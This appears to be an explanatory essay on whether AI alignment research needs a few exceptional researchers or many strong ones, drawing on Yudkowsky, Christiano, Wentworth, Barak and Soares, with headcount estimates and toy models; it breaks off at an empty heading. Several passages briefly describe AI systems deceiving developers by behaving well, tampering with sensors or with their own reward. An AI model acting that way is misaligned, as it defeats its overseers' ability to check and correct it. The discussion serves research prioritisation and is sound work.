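# Does technical AI safety need a few exceptional researchers or many strong ones?

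## What the disagreement is about

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from behaving catastrophically. The part that deals with what a system aims at is called alignment research. In the early 2020s, a few hundred people did this work full time in companies, university groups and small nonprofits, and they disagreed about how able a newcomer must be to help.

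In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, Trevor Levin (tlevin, 2022), an effective altruism community organiser, described two camps. One camp thinks the field needs a handful of "Von Neumann-style 'super-geniuses'" to bring about paradigm shifts, and that "mere geniuses" will get in the way and should go into AI governance or something else. (John von Neumann did major work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design.) The other camp thinks mere geniuses can help a good deal by doing machine learning engineering, interpretability research, "AI psychology" or data labelling. Levin placed this second camp at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

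He named nobody in the first camp and wrote only that members of the second "seem to think" this. His description is therefore one observer's impression, from a post urging young people to try technical research (advice he withdrew a year later). It is still a good place to start because it shows that the disagreement is about levels of skill as well as which research topics are best.

The levels are blurry. An exceptional researcher here means someone of von Neumann's very rare sort, and a strong researcher means someone in roughly the top one per cent of technical ability. Levin supposed that most people already know whether they are exceptional, from something like a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but around half of the six hundred or so contestants win one each year. Living medallists must number in the thousands, and very few of them are of von Neumann's calibre. The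 strong level is broad too, since the top one per cent of American adults is more than two million people. The two levels are far apart, and some of the more interesting positions fall between them.

### The work, and the word "paradigm"

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, problems and standards that lets the members of a field build on each other's work. Once a field has one, most of its scientists do what Kuhn called normal science. They work on puzzles that the paradigm supplies, and their colleagues can tell when a puzzle is solved. A paradigm shift happens when failures pile up and a new framework replaces the old one. Kuhn's example of a field before its first paradigm was optics before Newton, when rival schools began from different foundations and every author had to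 start more or less from scratch.

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. If they are right, "paradigm shift" is a slightly inaccurate name for what the first camp wants, because the field has no established framework to shift away from and someone would have to found one.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, huge collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs improve on some measure. Machine learning engineering, which is on the second camp's list, means building and running the software that does this. An engineer prepares data, spreads a training run over many processors, works out why the model has stopped improving, and sets up comparisons so that the results can be interpreted. Almost any safety experiment on a real model needs an engineer, even an experiment as simple as training the model to refuse certain requests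 and measuring how often it still complies.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Nobody writes the network's numbers by hand, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore record the network's internal activity as it runs, look for patterns that go with a recognisable concept or a step in a calculation, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as they predicted. Levin didn't define "AI psychology", but it presumably means studying a model from the outside, by putting it in different situations and recording what it does.

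Data labelling is humbler work, in which people judge examples or a model's outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether a reply gives dangerous help. Developers then train models on those judgements or test models against them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for improving chatbots' behaviour, relies on ratings of this kind.

Levin added that strong people could also be useful by distilling existing research, which means rewriting it so that others can understand it faster. He took the point from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had complained that many technical researchers write up their results poorly and that even the good writers spend a lot of time on it.

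### How many people do this work

Levin estimated that there were 100 to 200 full-time technical safety researchers in mid-2022, and thought there would still be fewer than 1,000 a few years later. He did not explain how he reached these figures, but similar estimates were widely circulated.

A more laborious count from the same year tallied the field organisation by organisation, using staff pages, LinkedIn, posts on research forums and enquiries to staff. It came to 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558. Eighty of the 277 were in a catch-all group of independent researchers, students and trainees. People quoting a figure of 300 in 2023 were rounding this count up, and one of them set it beside a guess of 100,000 for all machine learning researchers. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* started from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations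 in the field, and estimated 76 to 536 full-time equivalents in technical work, with a mean of 196. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) Levin's guess falls within both ranges.

In September 2025, a repeat of the organisation-by-organisation count found about 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organisations, roughly double the 2022 figure. The method was again rough, using web searches and an AI research tool to find the organisations and their websites to estimate staff. The list counts Apart Research, a small research nonprofit, twice, once with ten people and once with forty. It puts ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, though one of its members put the number at about eighteen. It also omits many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. These omissions probably outweigh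 the double counting. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may come from a longer search.

A partial count for 2026 covers only companies. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, reported 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai produced the number by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It defined safety staff broadly, including people working on security or on keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis, as well as fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to supply their own.

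Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 list had 40. Anthropic was growing fast, but the gap is so large that it must come mainly from different definitions of safety work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses an even broader definition, which includes much besides technical research, when it estimates in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. In the spring of 2026, people who follow hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable total.

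So the technical field probably had somewhat more than 600 people by late 2025, on a fairly narrow definition. None of these counts measures ability, so we can't use them to work out how many of these people are exceptional.

### Three claims that travel together

The first camp's position, as Levin reports it, contains three separate claims:

1. An exceptional researcher contributes far more than a strong one.
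2. A strong researcher contributes almost nothing.
3. A strong researcher does harm, by adding noise that buries the good work.

Each of these can be true while the one below it is false.

Strong researchers could make most of the progress even if each exceptional researcher gets far more done than each strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that one exceptional researcher does as much work as a hundred strong ones, and that the field has three exceptional researchers and six hundred strong ones. The three exceptional researchers would do as much work as three hundred strong ones, so the six hundred strong researchers would still do two thirds of the total.

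The sum assumes that contributions add up. Someone who thinks the field needs a paradigm will deny this, because no number of lesser results would amount to the missing idea. That is a reasonable objection, but it is a claim about the problem rather than about people. To conclude that strong researchers contribute almost nothing from the fact that exceptional ones contribute far more, one has to show that small contributions to alignment don't accumulate. Evidence that a few scientists write most of the important papers in physics, for example, would not show this.

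The claim that forgettable research does harm, rather than contributing almost nothing, depends on another premise, about the field's readers and funders. A thousand forgettable theorems do little damage to number theory, because mathematicians can recognise and ignore them. Forgettable research does harm when people cannot tell it from good research, or when it takes money and attention that good research needed.

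Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the alignment problem, asserts this premise outright. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the field has no way of recognising real progress, and that a billion dollars put into it would produce "mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere". But his complaint is mainly about which problems people choose. He thinks almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. A brilliant person can do that as easily as a strong one, and he does not expect "geniuses" with obvious achievements in other fields to do great alignment work even at five million dollars apiece, because they probably don't know where the real difficulties are and have mostly proved themselves in fields where you quickly find out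 whether you are right. He concedes that high-powered people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have better odds than someone picked at random.

So Yudkowsky only partly supports the first camp. He holds a strong form of the harm claim, but not as a claim about the difference between strong and exceptional people. He looks for the ability to notice the lethal difficulties without anyone else pointing them out, and he says he does not know how to train it.

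Levin himself does not keep the claims separate. He reports that the first camp thinks strong people will get in the way, then infers that if the camp is right, someone at the 99th percentile is "still basically useless". Getting in the way is worse than that. A useless researcher wastes one career and one salary, but a harmful one also sets back everyone else's work, so there is a stronger case for keeping that person out.

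### The range of positions

Two camps are too few for the views that people actually hold. The table runs from the most restrictive to the least.

| Who the field needs | Who thinks so | Why, in a line |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of exceptional people | The camp Levin left unnamed; Yudkowsky at MIRI comes nearest | Someone has to see the real difficulties unprompted, and almost nobody does |
| Many hundreds of exceptional people | Some participants in online debates about alignment | Understanding minds in depth is harder than anything humanity has yet done |
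| A good number of people at about the level of a physics postdoc | John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) | Below that level people find no foothold on the core problems |
| Many strong people | Redwood Research and Anthropic, by Levin's account | Engineering, interpretability and labelling give traction on the problem |

Yudkowsky fits the top row only loosely. "A handful" can mean that a handful would be enough or that only a handful exist. He says the second, writing that humanity has "only one gamepiece" able to write a list like his. But in the surviving worlds he imagines, a great many people work on alignment, including half of those who would have gone into string theory, and they have made real progress.

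The "hundreds" in the row below it is more a sign of despair than a recruitment target. Its proponent admitted making up the number and suggested that perhaps no set of people now alive could solve the technical problem.

Wentworth is gloomy about the field too. He thinks most of it has settled on easy problems, and he blames recruitment from student clubs, which bring in "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". Yet he sets the bar at about the level of a physics postdoc, far below von Neumann. By the definitions above, a physics postdoc is usually a strong researcher, not an exceptional one. He doesn't require the doctorate itself, since he has only an undergraduate degree, but he doubts that a doctorate in machine learning gives people the same general technical skill. So on how rare a talent the field requires, Wentworth is closer to the camp at Redwood and Anthropic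 than his tone suggests. He disagrees with them about what people should study first and which problems they should then work on.

Levin thought strong people should try technical AI safety because there was a good enough chance that Redwood was right, or that skills such as distillation were scarce enough. He also suspected that some of these people did not know they were strong.

Some people reject a single scale of ability and think the hard parts of alignment call for an unusual mind more than an extremely powerful one. Such a person can keep track of what makes sense without an established field to rely on, invent concepts, and move easily between the details and the large picture. The history of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent with goals, gives this view a little support. According to one participant in the debate, a very small group did the best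 work there over roughly a decade, and its members were very smart without being academic superstars. The group was as small as the first camp would predict, but its members were not the kind of researchers that camp was looking for.

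## Arguments from the nature of the problem

People who set a very high bar for alignment researchers usually do so because of how they see the problem. A problem can be hard because it needs an enormous amount of work, or because nobody below a certain level of ability can make progress on it. Classical mechanics and information theory probably took more ability from Newton and Shannon than rockets took from any one engineer, but rockets took far more hours of labour and many more setbacks. Much of the argument over skill is about which kind of difficulty alignment has, and some people suspect it has both.

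### Recognising progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that more money would produce mostly noise comes from point 38 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. As an argument it runs roughly like this:

1. The real problems of alignment are out of reach, so the people who enter the field anyway mostly work on something easier.
2. They can get papers and funding by appearing to succeed at the easier thing.
3. Nobody in the field can reliably tell real progress from the appearance of it.
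4. Therefore more money and more researchers would mostly add noise.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts much of the first two premises. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that many projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people choose tractable problems. But he thinks that in almost any kind of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it, which counts against the third premise. He was defending the idea that people could check alignment research done by AI systems, but the point applies to human research too. If he is right, a field of strong researchers could recognise and use an idea that none of them would have come up with.

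A participant on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, made a similar point in a discussion of Ben Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* (2025). He wrote that most academic work in any field does little to advance it, but progress often accumulates anyway. As long as a few people understand the problem that matters, he argued, someone usually notices a serious advance.

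Progress in alignment is a little harder to recognise than the comparison with other fields suggests. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but an alignment researcher whose method works on every existing model can't yet test it on a far more capable one. How easily people can recognise progress therefore depends on how much they can learn about later systems from today's.

In points 39 and 41 of his list, Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers without prompting, and he has little hope that people who waited for a persuasive argument will do real alignment work. He thinks reading the list doesn't make someone a core researcher. A core researcher could have written it from scratch, in his view, because finding and fixing its mistakes (he is sure it has some) takes the same ability. Nobody else had published such a list, even though he had been busy with other things for about five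 years, so he concludes that probably nobody else can.

The argument's weak step is inferring that nobody else could have written the list from the fact that nobody else did. Yudkowsky allows for one other explanation, that people with the knowledge couldn't write clearly enough. Christiano offers a more damaging one, that able people had no reason to make such a list a priority. He regards it as mainly rhetoric or teaching, thinks its topics reflect Yudkowsky's own preoccupations, and thinks more careful arguments exist elsewhere. His example is ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to tell you what it knows even when it could fool your instruments. By his count, the report covers at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ones in the report are not on that list.

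This is a good answer to the claim that only one person can do such work, but it does little to show that strong researchers who aren't exceptional could do it. Christiano is among the most respected people in the field, and perhaps only a few others could have written ARC's report.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team responded to Yudkowsky's points. Point 39 was among those they disagreed with most, since most of them thought people could make progress on the problems without generating all the arguments themselves. They split on points 38 and 41. Eight anonymous people is a tiny sample, some of them rated short summaries rather than the original text, and members of a field aren't the best judges of its quality. Because point 38 criticizes people like them, their split on it is more interesting than their disagreement with point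 39.

In point 40, Yudkowsky rejects the idea of recruiting proven geniuses from other fields. He worries that they have proved themselves only where feedback is quick. He also objects that they chose a field where their talent would show, which may not have been where humanity most needed it, and that they probably lack the ability he is looking for because it is rare. His grudging concession to talented, well-read young people comes in the same passage. He would have a little more hope, though not much, if funders separated two things: a credible promise of large rewards for good work once it is done, and advance payments to people who might do good work later.

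Somebody has to decide which work deserves the rewards, and he has just written that funders can't tell good work from bad unless he supervises them closely, which he lacks the stamina to do. Judging finished work is easier than predicting it, but if judges can do it well enough to hand out large sums, the field can recognise progress, and the case for "mostly noise" is weaker.

Christiano also doubts that Yudkowsky has any special insight into how research progresses. He cites Yudkowsky's expectations that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two wrong predictions are a small sample, but the second is close to the question of whether alignment needs a few people or many.

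### Why researchers choose easy problems

John Wentworth also thinks most of the field works on the wrong things. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is, and calls the habit "streetlighting". His first explanation for it in *The Field of AI Alignment* is selection, which doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

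Suppose Alice and Bob graduate from a mid-tier university with computer science degrees, and each goes through a training programme or gets a small grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets some small but tangible results and continues. His funders keep paying him because they can see that he is making progress, though they can hardly tell whether the work matters. If this happens across a field, most people end up on problems that yield visible results, regardless of how important those problems are.

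Wentworth thinks companies select among ideas in the same way. For example, the head of an AI company might want to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), need a safety strategy, and consult two clever people. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other has a view that, loosely interpreted, sometimes permits it. The company would adopt the second view, or a version of it even friendlier to racing.

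This sort of selection is hard to deny. But Wentworth admits that on this model the easy problems could still be the right ones. He takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, so the model explains how a field could go wrong without showing that this one has. The selection also has nothing to do with ability, since an exceptional researcher who got nowhere with ELK would leave just as Alice did, possibly sooner.

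Ability matters in Wentworth's second model, which he calls "flinching away". Carol is also working on ELK. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would see that anything was wrong, so there would be nothing to learn from and no signal to train on. She briefly wonders whether people could do without trustworthy sensors altogether. At this point, Wentworth says, she is thinking about the real problem for the first time. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. She may later justify this by saying that the simpler version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term systems which can then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about justifying it at all, because the people around her behave as if her work is useful.

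Wentworth uses this to argue that work on the hard problems requires a minimum level of technical skill. He says people turn away from these problems when they see no way to start, and that people below roughly the level of a physics postdoc don't see one. Physicists who have understood the hard parts, he says, tend to see ways to start at once. He has tried to train others to do the same and now thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. He concludes that the field should recruit physicists, preferably into a community mostly separate from the present one, where other people will reward progress on the core problems.

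Wentworth bases this mostly on his own experience with newcomers and the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. That crowd is a poor test because people who attend a theory conference have already chosen hard theoretical problems, so we can't tell how much of their persistence comes from their training. Wentworth also relies on his own judgment that they are making progress, and Yudkowsky disputes whether anyone can judge that.

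LessWrong users gave Wentworth's post mixed reviews when they later assessed the posts of 2024. One reviewer gave it minus four points and said he was wrong about things anyone could check, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a programme that places newcomers with experienced mentors. The reviewer gave no figures. If those trainees are better qualified than Wentworth supposes, his account of recruitment is weaker, because either newcomers are closer to his threshold than he thinks or people above it also choose the "easy" problems.

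The same reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because a sensible researcher considers how tractable a problem is. He attributed most of the post to taste, since Wentworth prefers physics-like approaches and the average alignment researcher doesn't. He also repeated an observation by Leo Gao, another participant in the debate, that in many fields most work is predictably poor but a few people do good work anyway. If so, Wentworth is holding alignment to a higher standard than most sciences meet.

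A more favourable reviewer gave the post four points and found the flinching model insightful, but doubted that people have to confront the whole problem directly. This reviewer thought that researchers with well-developed curiosity and research taste (the ability to pick problems that turn out to be worth the effort) can do great alignment work without trying to "solve alignment". Darwin's years studying barnacles might be an example from another science. On this view, someone who turns away from Carol's blank wall to study something puzzling but approachable is not necessarily wasting her time.

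### No single insight

The case for waiting for an exceptional person is strongest if one missing idea would make the rest of the problem solvable. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doesn't think such an idea exists. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues against the hope that companies could build an AI scientist, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful systems. One of his reasons also applies to human scientists. He expects safety to resemble computer security, which relies on several imperfect layers of protection rather than one brilliant trick.

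Even a very good idea needs infrastructure to put it into practice. Barak points out that a better way of finding software flaws would do little good if companies could not send signed updates to people's machines. People are also slow to adopt good practice. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a function for verifying data, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wants people to start collecting data, building evaluations and setting up monitoring now.

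His other main premise is that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of present ones, so what people learn from today's models will remain relevant. If both premises hold, strong researchers have a great deal of useful work to do, and most of it can be done without a genius. This is an inference from what he wrote, since he was not writing about whom to recruit.

When several imperfect layers have flaws in different places, an accident seldom gets past all of them. A critic would object that a clever adversary will look for a way through, and that a system much cleverer than its designers might find a weakness common to every layer. If it did, adding another layer of the same kind wouldn't help.

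Barak's comparison with aviation raises a similar worry. Modern airliners have about one fatal accident in sixteen million flights, but it took fifty years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall about a hundredfold. He grants that AI developers don't have fifty years. They would also need to survive their accidents, as the aviation industry did. He thinks they can, and his sixth thought is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He begins his argument with Kim Jong Un, whom he considers badly misaligned and who has more than fifty nuclear bombs.

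Some people go further and say that alignment is simply a machine learning problem. Progress in deep learning has come mainly from experiments, hacks and intuition, and they expect the same of alignment. They also think better models are turning alignment into a science by letting researchers run experiments instead of imagining them. The thin results so far don't trouble them, because all the effort put into alignment up to about 2023 would not have been enough to build GPT-4.

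MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Christiano thinks this failure is only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

People who see alignment as a machine learning problem may still want the best machine learning researchers in the world to work on it, in a programme as large as the one that produced the Covid vaccines. But machine learning at that scale also needs many engineers, and no single person has to work out the solution in advance.

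### Whether numbers can replace ability

Another argument for many strong researchers is that a larger population can make up for lower ability. A bigger field can specialise more and look at more data, and there is no sharp cutoff in ability below which people contribute nothing. Einstein found general relativity early and with little evidence, but without him other physicists would have found it later, once the data had become overwhelming. Proponents also point out that alignment made more progress between 2022 and 2024, after many newcomers arrived, than between 2005 and 2015.

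The comparison between the two periods is weak because much better language models appeared at about the same time as the newcomers, giving everyone something to experiment on. People who disagree about what counts as progress will also disagree about how much there was. A more basic objection is that some problems hardly benefit from extra people. A hard mathematical puzzle may need one person to understand all of it at once, and if its steps must be done in order, adding people won't speed it up. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that much of alignment has to be done in sequence like this.

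In the Einstein example, other physicists could have replaced him because the evidence would eventually have led them to the same answer. The example therefore supports relying on many strong researchers only if evidence about alignment arrives early enough to be useful. If it does, they can do what one exceptional researcher would have done sooner.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on agent foundations, guessed in the discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that alignment might take many hundreds of exceptional people. He was replying to someone who reserved the word "genius" for at most half a dozen living people, each of whom had created or greatly advanced a whole field single-handed. His guess implies that numbers matter, but by that standard there aren't hundreds of geniuses to recruit.

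The person he was answering was more hopeful. He argued that if a dozen universities each had a dozen people of the calibre of Scott Garrabrant, a leading agent foundations researcher, those 144 people would make alignment comparable in size to fields that have made significant progress in a decade. He added that some fields of this size make no such progress, and that rapid progress has usually also involved a few people of the rarer kind. He didn't think the field had to choose between a few exceptional researchers and many strong ones.

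### Whether failures come early enough to learn from

Yudkowsky doesn't think the answers have to be profound. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He illustrates the kind of idea it would contain with an example from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoids, fairly complicated functions that made networks with many layers hard to train. Then researchers adopted the rectified linear unit, which outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and it worked much better.

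The ReLU activation function, max(x, 0), is simple enough that a researcher doesn't need von Neumann's ability to write it down. The field took decades to find it, test it and spread the word, and could take that long because a network that trains badly harms nobody. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about alignment. He thinks ordinary human science would work out which ideas are sound if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

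But he thinks we won't get the retries. At some point people will first run a system capable of killing everyone, and if its alignment fails then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He calls this the "first critical try". Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects many of the worst problems not to appear in those systems. One such problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after it, when systems may already be hiding things from their developers.

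Christiano replies that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. They can also study deception in weak systems without waiting for it to arise on its own. Solving deception would let them go on to study later problems, which hardly matter otherwise because the deception will already have been fatal.

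Several DeepMind staff sided with Christiano on this. Two mostly agreed with the claim about a first critical try but called it misleading and cited his objection. On the claim that many problems stay hidden until late, one mostly agreed and another mostly disagreed. A third wasn't sure, but pointed out that researchers can look for examples in weaker systems, such as a model that tampers with its own reward. This answers the strong claim that nothing can be learned early, but it doesn't show that the early examples will resemble the later problems closely enough. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can anticipate all the dangerous problems.

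People's answers here depend partly on how fast they expect AI to improve. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), by someone who leans towards the theoretical side, lists "takeoff speeds" among the main sources of the dispute. If capabilities rise in small steps, each system is a fairly good guide to the next and developers can adjust their training as they go, but after a sudden jump, the last safe system may be a poor guide to the first dangerous one. Christiano expects gradual progress, though he warns that even this may leave little time between weak systems and very strong ones.

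The skill needed depends on when failures appear. If most failures show up early and do limited damage, a strong researcher can try a fix, watch it fail and try another. Six hundred people doing this will learn more than six, and they will recognise progress more easily because they can see what worked. But if the failures that matter first appear in a system nobody can stop, someone has to foresee them, and another six hundred people who can't will add little. Even then, the scarce ability is the foresight Yudkowsky describes, and he doesn't expect to find it by looking for the people with the highest measured intelligence.

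The answer may well lie between these cases, and Christiano's account allows for both kinds of work. He thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. For some of the highest-level questions, the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. One that Christiano mentions is how to tell whether an experiment on a weak model is a good analogy for the danger in a strong one. Many strong researchers can run such experiments, but it is less clear how many can judge the analogies, and a bad judgement could waste a lot of good experimental work.

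### How opinions have moved since

By December 2024 Wentworth had become more pessimistic. Much of his earlier optimism had rested on the hope that alignment would acquire a paradigm and speed up, which he now called "basically dead". His critics still disagreed with him a year or so later, when the reviewer who had defended prioritising tractable problems wrote that he basically stood by that defence. The person who ran the DeepMind survey also expected, about a year afterwards, that its results would still hold or would have shifted slightly further from Yudkowsky, though nobody had repeated the survey to check.

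In the 2025 discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a staff member of Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said he had grown pessimistic about solving the technical problems even with a hundred years to work on them. He accepted that agent foundations had produced some real advances in a decade, but he didn't think they clearly amounted to a tenth of what was needed. Meanwhile, the number of people working on "alignment" had grown roughly a hundredfold, and he thought most of them were streetlighting (working on what is easy to study rather than what matters most). He put his chance of success at perhaps 25 per cent if he had a hundred years and could build the field slowly himself.

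Another researcher in the discussion was encouraged by the same ten years. He listed advances in understanding how minds can generalise from old data to new, and a series of studies of the internal structure of neural networks that were starting to build properly on one another. He noted that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs about €1.2 billion a year, and guessed that AI safety and governance together had received less than that in twenty years. For a normal science with no deadline he would have called this very good progress, even if everything still had to go right on the first try at the end. But he didn't think the world had a hundred years, and he worried about "the sheer lack of time".

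Both of them would still have liked to raise human intelligence first, and by then Yudkowsky publicly favoured this too. This takes the exceptional-researcher view to its limit, since it relies on people cleverer than any now alive. Others expected more help from experience. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one commenter thought that a dangerous technology would probably give plenty of warnings that did damage without wiping out humanity, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them.

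A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* had tried to follow the arguments on both sides and thought they were unfinished. He wrote that people who work on alignment do not know how far the techniques that work on today's language models will carry over to much more capable systems.

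## What simple models say about skill and numbers

Whether many strong researchers can replace one exceptional researcher depends on how their efforts combine. People in this debate seldom state their assumption about this, but building even a small model requires stating it. The numbers in such models are mostly invented, so the models are useful mainly for showing which assumption produces the answer and how much the answer changes when that assumption changes.

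### Work with a fixed order

In a 2022 note on differential technological development (speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology), Nate Soares used a hypothetical example to illustrate his view that much of alignment work is serial, meaning its steps must follow one another. He supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. In his example, 900 of these can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

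Forty people can finish all this in 25 years. Four of them take one long piece each, and the other 36 complete five short pieces each, which makes 180 pieces, or 900 person-years. With four thousand people, the project still takes 25 years, because each of the four long pieces still takes one person that long. Another 180 people finish the short pieces in five years, and the remaining 3,816 have nothing to do.

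| People | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 4 | 250 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 25 |

Soares was arguing against researchers who justify speeding up AI by the safety work that comes with it. If AGI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, nobody finishes the long pieces in time, even if that work also supplied all 900 years of parallel labour.

The model leaves out differences in talent by assuming that anyone would take 25 years to finish one of the long pieces. You could add that someone like von Neumann would need only ten years, or that a strong researcher would never finish, but those are extra assumptions. The top row of the table also counts against the view that a handful of people would be enough. Four people with no one else to help would need 250 years, because nine tenths of the labour is parallel work that somebody still has to do.

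Soares thinks research on how AI systems behave is the easiest to divide up, since many people can make observations at once. He thinks theory is the most serial, because a field may have to train a new generation on half-right concepts before anyone sees past them, and he considers 25 years fast for that.

The general version of this limit is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains that if a share s of a job is serial, N processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), which cannot exceed 1/s. A serial share of ten per cent caps the speed-up at ten. Soares's cap is forty, because his four long pieces can run side by side. If each had to wait for the one before, alignment would take at least a hundred years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites Brooks's law, a warning from software engineering that the work of communicating grows with the square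 of the number of people. Forty people make 780 pairs who might need to talk, and four thousand make almost eight million.

Insights may instead arrive at random. Suppose each researcher has the same independent chance of finding the missing idea in any given year, and would take thirty years on average to find it alone. Ten researchers would then wait an average of three years for the first success, and n researchers would wait 30/n years. Doubling the number of researchers halves the wait, but only because this assumes that a researcher in her first week is as likely to succeed as one who has studied the problem for twenty years, which is hard to believe of a deep theoretical problem.

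Soares has also described the opposite extreme. He finds that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", because each new one with a vision pursues a new direction and hardly speeds up the others. If every vision would succeed after exactly thirty years of study, a hundred visionaries would take as long as one. He admits that real paths differ in length, so extra people help at least a little, depending on how short the shortest path could be. If a path is equally likely to take any time between twenty and forty years, one researcher needs thirty years on average, the first of ten to succeed needs just under 22, and the first of a hundred needs slightly more than twenty. Adding researchers protects the field against bad luck, but it can't bring the time below twenty years.

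### The best of many

Suppose now that only the best person's work matters. If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean.) The best of a hundred will be about 2.5 above it, and the best of a thousand about 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Under these assumptions, raising the pool's average ability can help more than enlarging it. If the mean were one standard deviation higher, the best of a hundred people would on average be about 3.5 above the original mean, and matching that from the original pool would take more than two thousand people.

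Research output may have a much heavier tail than a bell curve. In a power-law distribution, the share of people whose output exceeds x falls as 1/x^a, so a lower exponent a means more people with very high output. If a = 2, for example, doubling x divides that share by four. The expected output of the best of n people grows roughly as n^(1/a), provided a is greater than one.

| People | Expected best under a bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best under a power law with a = 2 (multiples of the lowest value) |
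|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |

The average output under this power law is 2 units, and the best of a thousand people produces about 56, or 28 times the average. A funder who could identify that person beforehand would get 28 times as much work for one salary as from an average hire. A funder who can't would have to pay all thousand to be sure of including her. The heavy tail also makes this wider search more worthwhile, because going from a hundred people to a thousand roughly triples the expected output of the best one. Whether to spend money on finding stars or on widening the search therefore depends on how well anyone can spot ability in advance.

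The answer also depends on whether only the best work counts. Together, the thousand people produce about 2,000 units, 56 of them from the star. If progress is the sum of everyone's contributions, losing her would reduce it by less than three per cent.

Economists use the same mathematics for ideas, in models where researchers search at random and keep the best idea found so far. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, cites a result by Samuel Kortum that growth in such models can stay steady only if ideas follow a power law. This is a requirement of the models, not evidence that real ideas, let alone researchers, follow a power law. The models do suggest that a researcher could also be exceptional by trying more ideas, since someone who tries ten times as many has ten times as many chances to find a very good one.

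Both columns of the table are based on the assumption that newcomers are similar in ability to the people already in the field. The next nine hundred people would raise the expected best by less than the table implies if the ablest people joined early because they saw the problem first, and by more if the ablest people have never heard of the problem.

### At least one insight

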